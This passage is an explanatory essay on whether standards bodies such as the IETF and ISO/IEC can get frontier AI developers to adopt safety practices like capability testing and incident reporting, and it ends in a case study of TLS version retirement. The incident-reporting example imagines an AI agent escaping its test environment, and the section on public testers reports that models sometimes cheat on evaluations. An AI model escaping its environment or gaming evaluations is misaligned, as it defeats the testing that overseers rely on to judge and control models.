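# Can Consensus Standards Bodies Get Competing AI Developers to Adopt Frontier Safety Practices?

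## What standards bodies do, and which AI safety practices are at issue

A technical standard is a written description of how to build, run or test something, meant for many separate organisations to use. Some standards have the force of law. Companies follow the rest by choice, because customers ask for them, because their products have to work with other companies' products, or because using an existing method is easier than inventing one. A consensus standards body writes standards through an open process in which participants have to answer objections. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes them for the protocols that carry internet traffic. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover a far wider range of subjects, from screw threads to artificial intelligence.

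The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compete with one another, and much safety work slows them down. If one of them spends a month testing a model before release, a rival may sell something newer in the meantime. Standards bodies such as ISO and the IETF can agree on what careful testing consists of and publish that as a standard, in the hope that developers will come to treat it as normal practice, but they cannot order developers to do the testing.

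### How the IETF writes a standard

The IETF dates from 1986 and has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and everyone takes part as an individual, even if their employer pays them to be there. The IETF counts more than 7,000 active participants a year. In June 2025 its chair, Roman Danyliw, said it had about 125 working groups, according to dig.watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025), and more than half of the participants come from industry.

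Work begins when somebody posts an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing that expires after six months unless it is revised. If a working group takes up the draft, its members debate and revise it, mostly by email. Once the group's chair decides the group has reached "rough consensus", the IETF's technical leadership and the organisation as a whole review the draft. Editors then publish it as a numbered document called an RFC, short for the old title Request for Comments.

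Rough consensus depends on whether a group has weighed the objections, not on a vote. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) gave the example of an engineer who objects that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The group replies that it already has a lot of code resembling X, and that an untested design might not work with existing systems. If the chair judges that the group weighed the objection, the work goes ahead over the engineer's protest. The work should not go ahead if many participants merely repeat that the objection is invalid. Resnick also rejected agreement reached because an objector gave up from exhaustion, or because two objectors each dropped a complaint in exchange for the other doing the same.

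The IETF works this way because anyone can join. *Making Decisions in the IETF*, a July 2026 draft (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), argues that voting would therefore invite vote stuffing. It would let a chair give weight to whether the people who would have to implement a proposal are interested in it. In practice, the IETF probably doesn't avoid voting so strictly. Resnick complained that many of its decisions had become indistinguishable from votes, and its guide for working groups still asks for agreement from "a very large majority of those who care".

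Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. In *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, Alvestrand (2004) defined a standard as an agreed description of how to do something, for those who want to do it, and said the IETF does not try to mandate or police its use. He named interoperability as the benefit, meaning that products from different makers work together. Danyliw likewise said that the IETF judges its success by whether people choose to adopt its work.

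The IETF reserves the higher of its two grades of standard for specifications that have already been adopted. Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a May 2026 draft revision of the rules, a Proposed Standard has to be stable and well reviewed, but usually needs no record of use. To become an Internet Standard, a specification needs significant implementation and successful operation in the field. The IETF labels specifications "Historic" when newer ones have replaced them or they have fallen out of use.

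### How ISO and IEC write one

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. A company that wants to influence a standard normally works through its own country's body, which nominates experts and votes. ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. ANSI provides its secretariat, and ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD and the Partnership on AI among the organisations that have a formal liaison with the committee.

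ISO/IEC (2026) set out the following route in the current edition of their joint procedures. "Participating members" are the countries that have committed to working on a given committee and voting.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) willing to supply experts |
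| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and the committee responds to every comment | The chair's judgement that there is consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same thresholds as at enquiry |
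| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes within six weeks | Nothing further |

The ballots and comment periods alone take 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting drafting time. A chair may shorten the process by skipping the committee stage, and a draft that passes its enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though this deadline can be extended once, by up to a year. A committee can issue a Technical Specification, which needs fewer steps, for a subject that is still developing, or a Publicly Available Specification for an urgent market need.

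ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Committee leaders must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but it is not a veto. At the ballot stages, a country's no vote counts only if it gives technical reasons. The IETF also has a duty to answer objections. The main differences are that individuals raise them at the IETF and a chair judges the outcome, while at ISO and IEC countries raise them and a ballot decides. A single AI developer cannot block a standard in either process, but it is free to ignore a standard it argued against.

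ISO also does not check whether products or organisations meet its standards. Such checking, by test, audit or certification, is called conformity assessment. Anyone who wants a certificate has to get it from a separate certification company.

### Government agencies and industry clubs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works differently from consensus standards bodies. *U.S. Standards System* describes it as a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce and the country's national measurement institute. A 1995 law requires it to coordinate the government's work on standards with that of the private sector. NIST supports using voluntary consensus standards in place of ones the government writes for itself.

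NIST staff also write their own guidance, which they can issue without a ballot. They usually invite public comment and then decide what to publish. They developed the AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, this way. The framework provides a vocabulary of AI risks and a method for mapping, measuring and managing them. Companies do not have to use it, though NIST has been working to bring its main concepts into international standards.

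An industry club, by contrast, chooses its members. The obvious example among frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Such a club can move quickly and bring together most of the companies that would have to carry out its agreements. But outsiders, such as academics or smaller competitors, have no right to an answer when they raise a sound technical objection.

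### From a practice to an enforced standard

People often say that an industry "has a standard" when they mean quite different things. Five steps lie between a good idea and a rule with consequences. Take a test of whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon:

1. The practice exists. One developer runs such a test on its own models.
2. Somebody writes it down, in enough detail for a stranger to repeat it.
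3. A consensus standards body publishes the description as a standard.
4. Developers follow it. This is adoption, and it means actual use of the test, not a promise to use it.
5. Somebody checks, and a developer that departs from the standard loses something by it.

The penalty for not meeting a standard can come from a private party instead of a government. A large customer can refuse to buy. A gatekeeper, meaning a party that can shut out those who do not meet a standard, can refuse to deal with them, as a web browser can block connections to a site with outdated encryption.

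A practice may not move from one step to the next, and it may not take the steps in this order. NIST's framework is a written practice that companies can follow, although no consensus body has voted on it. A legislature can punish companies for neglecting a practice that no standard describes. Many published standards have few users, so the existence of a standard is weak evidence that anyone follows it. A developer's public commitment to a practice also falls short of adoption.

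### The safety practices in question

Six practices recur in proposals for frontier AI. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its protections hold. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model.

- Dangerous-capability evaluations before release. A tester might give two groups of novices the same laboratory planning task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The difference is the model's "uplift". NIST has a draft guide to evaluating uplift open for public comment until February 22, 2027.
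- Misuse safeguards. For example, a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with making a nerve agent, and runs a second program that watches for users who disguise the request.
- Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. One protection is a rule that two employees must approve any copy.
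- Incident reporting. A developer whose AI agent breaks out of its test environment tells a public authority, and perhaps other developers, within a fixed number of days. NIST has recently published key practices for incident readiness and response during training and evaluation.
- Outside audit. An independent firm reads the developer's internal records and establishes whether it ran the tests it claims to have run.
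- Published safety frameworks. In these documents a developer names the risks it tests for and what it will do at which results, for instance that it will hold back a model with a certain level of biological uplift until stronger safeguards are in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are of this type.

A developer's incentives to adopt these six practices unprompted vary widely. Securing model weights protects its most valuable property, while reporting an incident mostly helps other people and may embarrass the developer. None of the six does much for interoperability, which Alvestrand named as the benefit of an internet standard. A model will run in customers' software just as well if its developer skipped every dangerous-capability test.

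### The public testers

Two government bodies already test frontier models. One is the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its researchers evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and try to defeat their safeguards. Developers have given it access to models by agreement, sometimes before release.

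Its American counterpart has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025). An executive order from President Trump then renamed AI "super intelligence" in federal usage. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the rush at NASA to comply, and *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. As of late November 2026, NIST's page for the centre is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The body is the same, and NIST still describes its role as industry's main point of contact for testing in the June 2025 wording,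 with "SI" replacing "AI". Some of its assessments still carry the older initials.

CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and works with NIST staff to help industry write voluntary standards. Its remit includes resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and working for US dominance of international standards, so it has its own interests in the standards process as well as providing technical advice. Testing is difficult, partly because models sometimes cheat on evaluations, as the centre's own researchers have documented.

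Neither institute is a consensus standards body, and a developer can withdraw from a voluntary testing agreement, so testing still depends on developers' own choices. A developer might announce that it complies with an ISO and IEC standard for uplift testing. If it was already running the same tests, the standard has not changed what it does. If all of its rivals adopted the standard on the same day, complying put it at no disadvantage. The hard case is when the tests delay its release by a month and a competitor releases a model without them. The question is whether a published consensus standard would change what a developer does when a rival has not adopted it.

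## Three views of what standards can do for AI safety

People who write about AI governance disagree about whether a developer would follow a safety standard that its rivals ignore. Some think open, private standard-setting is the best tool available, and that companies have enough reasons to follow the results. Others think standards mostly spread the leaders' existing practices to other companies, and can't make a leader give up time or money. Under a third, middle view, standards bodies write the technical content, and governments, customers or certifiers make companies use it.

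### The case for private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue at length that private standards are the most promising "second-best" approach to governing AI. An ideal system would be democratically accountable, expert, quick to change and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. A long public consultation, for example, makes a rule more accountable but delays it. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare standards with the alternative that dominates the debate, ordinary regulation such as the EU's AI Act, rather than with an ideal system. They cite the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against the "nirvana" fallacy of rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an imaginary one.

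Mueller and Yoo start from the premise that somebody will write detailed specifications for AI in any case. An auditor needs something to audit against, and a court deciding whether a developer was careless needs something to compare its conduct with. The open question is who will write the specifications. Mueller and Yoo point out that standards already govern the internet, mobile networks, cybersecurity and encryption (for example TLS, the protocol that protects web connections). From that history they draw four comparisons with regulation.

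One of Mueller and Yoo's arguments is that when a specification is bad, a binding rule forces every company to adopt its flaws. Governments also have a poor record of choosing technical standards. Mueller and Yoo give the example of the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encryption hardware that would let law enforcement read protected messages. A researcher showed that it had serious security flaws, few people adopted it, and the government dropped it within a few years. They point out that it did little damage because companies were free to ignore it.

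When adoption is voluntary, by contrast, users decide which standard prevails. They chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for connecting devices to a local network because it had better range and speed, though many people had expected Bluetooth to prevail. Standards bodies also compete. In the mid-1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew frustrated with the slow debate at the IETF and founded the World Wide Web Consortium. On this argument, the possibility of such departures keeps standards bodies responsive.

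Mueller and Yoo also consider a gentler kind of regulation, in which the government sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. This works for air pollution, where a regulator can set an emissions limit. They doubt it works for AI, whose risks can rarely be reduced to one number. A general duty to be safe would leave companies, especially small ones, unsure what compliance requires.

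Mueller and Yoo next compare expertise. Agencies struggle to hire the people they need because a newly qualified AI researcher can earn as much as $800,000 a year in the private sector. The people who build AI systems see failures first-hand and learn which remedies work. They are also more likely to follow a rule in earnest if they helped write it. Mueller and Yoo want outsiders involved too, because technical choices often contain value judgements. Somebody designing a test for bias has to decide how much discrimination is tolerable, and the public will not accept for long that companies decide this alone.

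Another argument for standards is speed. EU officials spent more than a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would serve a single purpose, and the success of ChatGPT forced lawmakers to overhaul it. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. A California bill, SB 1047, set a threshold of 10^26 before the governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with far less computation. Legislators can amend such thresholds, but only through formal procedures. A standards group needs no legal authority to start work, and its members are less likely to be surprised by advances they made themselves.

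Finally, national laws apply only within a country's borders, while a company can follow one international standard everywhere. Mueller and Yoo concede that AI needs this uniformity much less than the internet does. A treaty could harmonise national laws more thoroughly, but they see little prospect of one because the major powers have so often failed to agree on privacy and data flows.

None of this yet explains why a company would accept a standard that costs it something. Mueller and Yoo take up the problem directly. Companies readily adopt standards that make products work together, they write, but other AI standards would bring compliance costs with no immediate return. They give anti-discrimination standards as an example, and dangerous-capability tests seem to belong in the same group. They name several pressures that could still bring companies round:

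- If voluntary efforts look inadequate, the government may impose something harsher. It should therefore keep watching the industry and keep the threat believable.
- A company whose AI injures someone can already face a claim for negligence or a defective product. Having followed a widely accepted standard is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that it took reasonable care. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company for misleading claims, which would include falsely saying that it follows a standard.
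- Suppose industry moves to a lenient standards body, while academics and civil society groups stay behind and write a stricter standard. A company that chose the lenient one would invite a public backlash, and possibly legislation.

Most of these pressures depend on the government. Without the courts and the threat of new law, only reputation is left. The argument for "private" governance therefore relies on the state just where safety is expensive, and a developer that expects no legislation has less to fear than Mueller and Yoo suppose. Their account of the backlash also assumes that the public can tell a strict standard from a lenient one. That may be realistic for discrimination in hiring, but it is a lot to expect for a test of how far a model helps novices plan laboratory work.

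Mueller and Yoo also acknowledge that large companies can pay specialists to attend every meeting and can steer a standard to raise smaller rivals' costs. They reply that the same companies also dominate lobbying and public consultations, and that chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers want different things. The second reply is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the handful of frontier developers probably want much the same thing when deciding whether a test should hold up a release.

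One remedy they suggest is a stricter definition of consensus. If civil society groups make up 15 percent of participants and most of them object, the other 85 percent can still reach "consensus" after a genuine effort to resolve the objection. A body could instead require agreement within each class of participant, which would protect the minority but presumably slow the process.

Setting standards too early is also a danger. In the 1980s, ISO planned an elaborate set of networking standards in advance, with the backing of many governments. It lost to the IETF's simpler protocols, which engineers had already shown to work. Mueller and Yoo admit that waiting for proof could expose the public to avoidable harm, but an untested safety standard may give only the illusion of safety.

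They are also unhappy with the bodies that write AI standards now, and the kind of standard-setting they argue for only partly exists in AI. Independent experts and civil society groups have no formal way to take part directly in ISO and IEC work, and the main AI management standard costs 199 Swiss francs to read.

### Why leaders may ignore a standard

The opposing argument is that standards spread existing practices to other companies but don't change what the leading developers do. A committee can hardly agree on a test method until someone has invented it and shown that it works, and in frontier AI that is usually a leading developer or a public tester. By the time the standard comes out, the leaders are already doing what it describes or have moved on to something else. The standard is still useful to a company that has never tested a model for biological risks, because it explains how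 to do so.

Standards normally trail the practices of the leading companies. For most products this would matter little, because the main concern is the least safe products. Electrical safety standards, for example, work by keeping the worst toasters off the market. With AI, much of the concern is about the most capable models, which a few companies build. A standard could in principle get ahead of these companies' practices, but that would be unusual.

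Competition makes the problem worse. *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a forum post introducing a report on standards from the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, expressed hope that international standards could ease the pressure to race by building trust among developers and encouraging them to share information about dangers. The post also described the leading labs as "notably absent" from standards work.

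An example with invented figures shows when the hope is reasonable. Suppose a month of testing costs a developer $50 million, and being a month ahead of its only rival is worth $200 million, with the rival losing the same amount. If the rival tests, the developer can skip the tests, save $50 million and take the lead. If the rival skips them, a developer that tests spends $50 million and falls behind. In both cases, skipping leaves the developer $250 million better off. Publishing a standard doesn't change these amounts. A penalty could make testing the better choice, but if a developer had a one-in-four chance of being caught skipping the tests, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion.

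Now suppose that having both developers test is also worth $300 million to each of them, perhaps because their managers fear a disaster. If the rival tests, testing is now worth $250 million (the $300 million less the cost of the tests), against $200 million for skipping. If the rival skips, a developer still does better by skipping too. So each developer will test if it is confident that the other will. A standard could then help without any penalty, because it would give both companies the same description of the test, and conformity assessment would let each see that the other had run it. How much a standard can do without penalties therefore depends largely on whether developers want to be careful but fear being undercut, or would skip the tests regardless.

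Developers' plans to police themselves drew criticism in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the three companies planned to set up their own standards body without government oversight. They had initially wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order for it failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

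That same week, Bill Gates and Nick Clegg both rejected self-regulation. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said AI needs safeguards beyond self-regulation and called on Congress to legislate, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). Geo News (2026), which carried the story under the same title, summarised him as saying that safeguards would not dramatically hinder the industry. If he is right, the main obstacle is less the burden of safeguards than the disadvantage of being the only company to adopt them, and a law that bound every company would remove that disadvantage.

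Clegg, a former Meta executive, said that AI labs can't keep assessing themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He also criticized existing legislation, calling the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" designed before ChatGPT. Mueller and Yoo are critical of existing legislation too, but unlike Clegg, they would leave the matter to companies.

Gates and Clegg can make this argument without believing that catastrophe is near. *Bill Gates calls for government safeguards on AI development* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Gates does not regard humans losing control of AI as the urgent risk. *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg* (Lester, 2026) reports that Clegg has dismissed technology leaders' warnings as "apocalyptic hyperbole". Their objection is to conflicts of interest, and it would apply to accountants as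 well as to AI developers.

It is less clear how far the complaint applies to open consensus standards. At ISO and IEC, national bodies vote on the text, so developers do not set their own requirements. But they may still assess their own compliance, and if nobody else looks at the test results, it matters little that outsiders wrote the standard.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on November 18, draws a similar lesson from the UK's experience with voluntary testing. The committee praises the UK AI Security Institute but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when public and company safety assessments differ. The developer decides whether a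 model's safeguards are good enough, even if the institute's researchers think they are too weak.

The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, of independent verification of safety claims, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt deployment. Several of these gaps concern practices that advocates hope to standardise. A standard for incident reports could specify what they contain and when they are due, but it would not fill the gap the committee describes, because companies could still choose not to report.

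The committee's central argument is that decisions about which risks society should accept belong to a government accountable to Parliament. It recommends combining five approaches, including targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. Voluntary standards are not among them. Yet the committee also observes that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Mueller and Yoo raise the same difficulty with national law, and a convention would have to overcome the disagreements that make them doubt treaties.

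### Standards that rely on someone else's force

Writers who take a position between these two think standards bodies are good at producing certain kinds of technical content but poor at getting reluctant companies to use it. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about harmful bias in large language models, choosing them for the variety of their viewpoints. They treat bias as an illustrative case and do not expect every finding to hold for other areas of AI.

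Roberts and Ziosi base their argument on two purposes a standard can serve. Some standards provide interoperability, like a common railway gauge, and industry needs little encouragement to follow them. Others limit harm to third parties, like a pollution standard. A company that follows this second kind bears the cost while other people get most of the benefit, so it needs an incentive from outside the standard. They argue that most AI safety standards are of this second kind.

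Outside pressure to adopt a standard can come from a law that refers to it. European standards organisations are writing standards to accompany the AI Act, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The standards are formally voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them has to show its compliance some other way.

Customers can also press developers to adopt standards. In what academics call the "New Walmart Effect", a dominant buyer changes how its suppliers behave by requiring certificates from them. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this would work as well for advanced AI, because a few developers sell general-purpose models to buyers in every industry, and no single buyer has as much power over them as Walmart has over its suppliers. Their interviewees added that developers change their models constantly, so a certificate for a model might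 lose its value soon after it is issued. Certifying the developer's organisation and procedures may be more practical, though it reveals less about any particular model.

The interviewees reported that few companies adopt international AI standards. They named ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, as an exception, and Anthropic uses it. Part of the problem is that companies have too many documents to choose from. Industry groups and government institutes issue their own guidance and benchmarks, often faster than standards bodies and in closer contact with developers, and several interviewees felt overwhelmed by the volume.

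Participation was also uneven. Some large technology companies place experts on several countries' national committees, which gives them influence over more than one vote at ISO and IEC. OpenAI and some other advanced developers were largely absent. Interviewees suggested that these companies have no tradition of standards work and little reason to start. Civil society groups often lack the time to take part, and one interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

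Fairness raised a problem that more technical knowledge can't settle. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If an employer picks 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 70 percent, which is below the threshold. One interviewee said that using a standard built on this rule would be illegal in the UK. Dangerous-capability tests may be easier to agree on, since countries disagree less about whether a model should help make nerve agents than about what counts as fair hiring, though they still have to decide how much help is too much.

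Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional bodies should avoid "leading-edge" problems, for which methods are still changing, and concentrate on "trailing-edge" ones that experts understand well. ISO has been moving in this direction since the 1990s, and its standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. Quicker organisations would write the detailed specifications. Candidates include government AI institutes and MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.

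Roberts and Ziosi expect standards for advanced models to need at least two layers, whereas a single document giving the dimensions and required strength is enough to build and test a shipping container. An international standard might, for example, require a developer to test each new model for biological risks, record the method and name the manager who decides on release. A separate specification, revised every few months, would list the test tasks and the scoring rules.

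They reject replacing the old bodies altogether, as happened when the IETF overtook ISO in internet standards. AI developers don't need common protocols as internet companies did, but ISO's links to governments and certification companies could supply some of the missing pressure to adopt standards. They also reject speeding up ISO's procedures, because that could weaken the consensus that gives its standards authority and would still leave it slower than a consortium. Their own proposal has a gap too, since they found that ISO and IEC's links with the government AI institutes appear weak.

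On this view, the objection about the vanguard is mostly right, but a standard that trails the leading developers can still be valuable if a regulator or customer then requires everyone to meet it.

When should they require it? Nottingham (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy*, advises policymakers to be patient. He writes about internet standards and sees several problems with a law that names a standard before anybody has used it:

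- Voluntary use is the test of whether a standard is any good. A mandate removes the test, and the companies it will bind come to the meetings to compete instead of to collaborate.
- Consensus works when participants want roughly the same thing. Engineers can weigh technical arguments, but they have no special skill at settling conflicts over values, and the usual result is no agreement at all.
- Countries have different policy goals, while an internet standard is meant to work everywhere.
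- A body of technical experts does not represent the public, so it lacks the legitimacy to make a contested political decision that legislators have passed to it.

Nottingham recommends that policymakers hint that an industry standard would be useful, and refer to one in law only after some market adoption has shown that it works. He says this requires somebody who broadly shares the policy goal to drive the work, and policymakers to accept that it will be slow. If the companies concerned stay out of the process, they may later complain, fairly, that they can't implement the result. The absence of OpenAI and others from ISO and IEC's work would matter for this reason alone.

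Even a proven standard leaves choices open, and Nottingham would give these to a separate body he calls a "configuration layer". It would decide only how to use existing technology to reach a goal that policymakers have set. The European Commission has proposed a forum of this kind for internet security standards. If a legislature decided that AI models must not give novices serious help with biological weapons, an AI equivalent might work out which existing tests and pass marks would satisfy that requirement.

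The advice is hard to reconcile with what Roberts and Ziosi found. They think companies will seldom adopt a harm-limiting standard without outside pressure, but he would withhold that pressure until companies have adopted it. If they are right and his advice is followed, a safety standard might never be adopted. It may be enough for two or three developers to use a test and show that it is workable. A government or a large customer could then insist that the rest use it, and the leaders' habit of moving first would become an advantage. But this works only for practices that at least some developers adopt unprompted.

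### What would decide between them

These views make different predictions, and the history of other standards can test some of them.

The most important disagreement is about what causes adoption. When companies have accepted a security measure that cost them money or customers, they may have done so because a respected body recommended it, because their peers were adopting it, or because somebody was about to shut them out. All of these can happen within a year or two, so the order of events matters. A rise in use soon after the standard was published would support Mueller and Yoo's view. If use stayed flat for years and then jumped when a browser maker or regulator announced a deadline, that would suggest companies were forced to adopt the measure.

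It also matters whether outsiders can check the practice. Anyone can connect to a website and see which version of an encryption protocol it accepts, but outsiders can't see by default whether a developer tested an unreleased model properly or what it did with the results. Customers can't insist on a standard they have no way to check, and rivals can't be reassured by one, so both the argument from force and the hope that careful developers will trust each other depend on outside checks.

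The two sides disagree about speed partly because they use different comparisons. Mueller and Yoo compare standards bodies with legislatures, while Roberts and Ziosi compare them with the pace of AI development. A standards process can be faster than legislation and still much slower than AI development. Fairness is a separate matter that depends on who takes part. A standard written without civil society groups may lack public legitimacy, and one written without frontier developers may be impractical.

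If a developer would rather not follow a standard, those who might enforce it include legislatures, courts, insurers, large customers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Each would need the legal or commercial power to refuse a frontier developer, and a reason to use that power even when the developer's model is the best one available.

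## How TLS 1.0 and 1.1 were retired

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts connections to any web address that begins with "https" and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The software company Netscape designed the first versions in the 1990s under the name SSL. The IETF then took over the work and published TLS 1.0 in January 1999, TLS 1.1 in April 2006, TLS 1.2 in August 2008 and TLS 1.3 in August 2018. It formally deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2021.

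By that time the main browsers had already stopped accepting the old versions by default. But they did this only when very few connections still used those versions, and most websites had moved to TLS 1.2 before anyone threatened to block them. So the order of events is weaker evidence than it seems that companies change when somebody is about to shut them out.

### How a browser and a server choose a version

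A browser opens a connection with a message that gives the newest version of TLS it supports. The server answers with the newest version that both sides support. If the browser offers TLS 1.2 and the server supports only TLS 1.0, they use TLS 1.0, and the user normally notices nothing. This fallback let operators upgrade their servers one at a time, but it also meant that an operator who never upgraded could still serve every visitor.

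An attacker who controls the network between a client and a server, for instance in a hotel, can try to push them onto an older version of TLS than they would have chosen. As a defence, both sides finish the opening exchange by checking a digest of all the messages they have sent. In TLS 1.0 and 1.1, that digest depends on SHA-1, which is a weak way to compute it. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) estimates that such a downgrade would take 2^77 operations, which is a great deal of computing but well below what cryptographers now consider safe.

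For years, attackers had a much easier way to make browsers use an older version of TLS. Some faulty servers closed the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't support, so browsers tried again with an older one. *TLS Fallbacks are Dead* (2016) shows Internet Explorer and Edge offering TLS 1.2, then TLS 1.0 after the server closes the connection. An attacker could trigger the same retry by cutting off the first attempt. By 2016 Chrome and Firefox showed an error instead of retrying. Engineers had also added a marker to the second attempt so that up-to-date servers could detect and reject a suspicious retry.

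A browser and a server have to agree on a TLS version, so a server that still accepts TLS 1.0 mainly endangers visitors whose browsers accept it too. Either side can remove the danger by refusing the old version. One exception is the DROWN attack, described in SSL Labs' *SSL Pulse*, in which a server's support for the very old SSL 2.0 helps an attacker break connections that use newer versions.

### Ten years with a better version available

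The IETF recommended TLS 1.2 from 2008, but it took about five years to start to catch on. In 2018, after *Intent to Deprecate* (Benjamin, 2018) proposed dropping the old versions, Chrome engineer Adam Langley cited research showing this delay. Firefox, the last major browser to add support for TLS 1.2, did so only in 2014, according to Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites*. Many people thought TLS 1.0 was good enough, and an operator who installed TLS 1.2 in 2010 would have gained very little anyway, because most visitors' browsers couldn't use it.

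Researchers then found practical attacks. The BEAST attack, demonstrated in 2011, exploited the way TLS 1.0 encrypts data in blocks. It mixes each block with the encrypted block before it, so the first block of a new batch needs a starting value. TLS 1.0 took that value from the end of the previous batch, which an eavesdropper had already seen. An attacker who could also make the victim's browser send chosen text could then test guesses at a secret, such as the cookie that keeps the victim logged in to a bank. TLS 1.1 had already fixed the problem by using a fresh starting value for each batch.

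BEAST did not end the use of TLS 1.0, because browser makers found a way to block the attack without changing versions. SSL Labs no longer regards it as a threat. Many websites also switched to RC4, a stream cipher, but new research in early 2013 showed that RC4 was weak as well. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 offered only RC4 and the kind of block cipher that BEAST had attacked, as Benjamin pointed out, so anyone who wanted a sound cipher now had to move to TLS 1.2.

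In October 2014, Google researchers published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS 1.0. The attacker first forced the browser to fall back to SSL 3.0, then recovered the encrypted text a byte at a time, using an average of 256 requests per byte. A variant published that December also worked against some TLS products, but only those that failed to check the padding at the end of a message. Browser makers started to switch off SSL 3.0 within about two months, and the IETF deprecated it in June 2015, a pattern that TLS 1.0 later followed on a larger scale.

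These attacks probably helped persuade operators to upgrade, and Netcraft dates the push for newer versions to the period when people came to understand the flaws in SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0. But browsers gained support for TLS 1.2 around the same time, and server software was catching up. Operators also stood to benefit from upgrading because HTTP/2, a faster way of delivering web pages, requires TLS 1.2 in practice. The available evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed. By October 2018, 94 percent of the sites in SSL Labs' survey supported TLS 1.2.

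### The payment-card deadline

The card companies were the first to set a date. Their joint council writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which businesses that take cards must follow by contract. In April 2015 the council told these businesses to stop relying on SSL and early TLS to protect card data by June 30, 2016. That December it moved the deadline to June 30, 2018.

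The council could impose real costs on a shop, but it still gave everyone two more years to comply. Its rule permitted TLS 1.1 under some conditions and didn't apply to websites that have nothing to do with payments. Netcraft notes that it also never covered systems that didn't use TLS to protect data. The rule probably helped a good deal with shopping sites, since many had moved off the old versions by the time browsers dropped them. Google also cited it as one of its reasons for dropping those versions, so the rule had some influence on sites that didn't take card payments.

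### The browser makers act together

In October 2018, four months after the card deadline, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in the first half of 2020. The announcements were Benjamin's *Modernizing Transport Security* (2018) for Chrome, Microsoft (2018) for Edge and Internet Explorer, Mozilla's *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018) for Firefox, and Apple's *Deprecation of Legacy TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Versions* for Safari. Each announcement included some measure of how many connections still used the old versions.

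| Browser | Connections on the old versions | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
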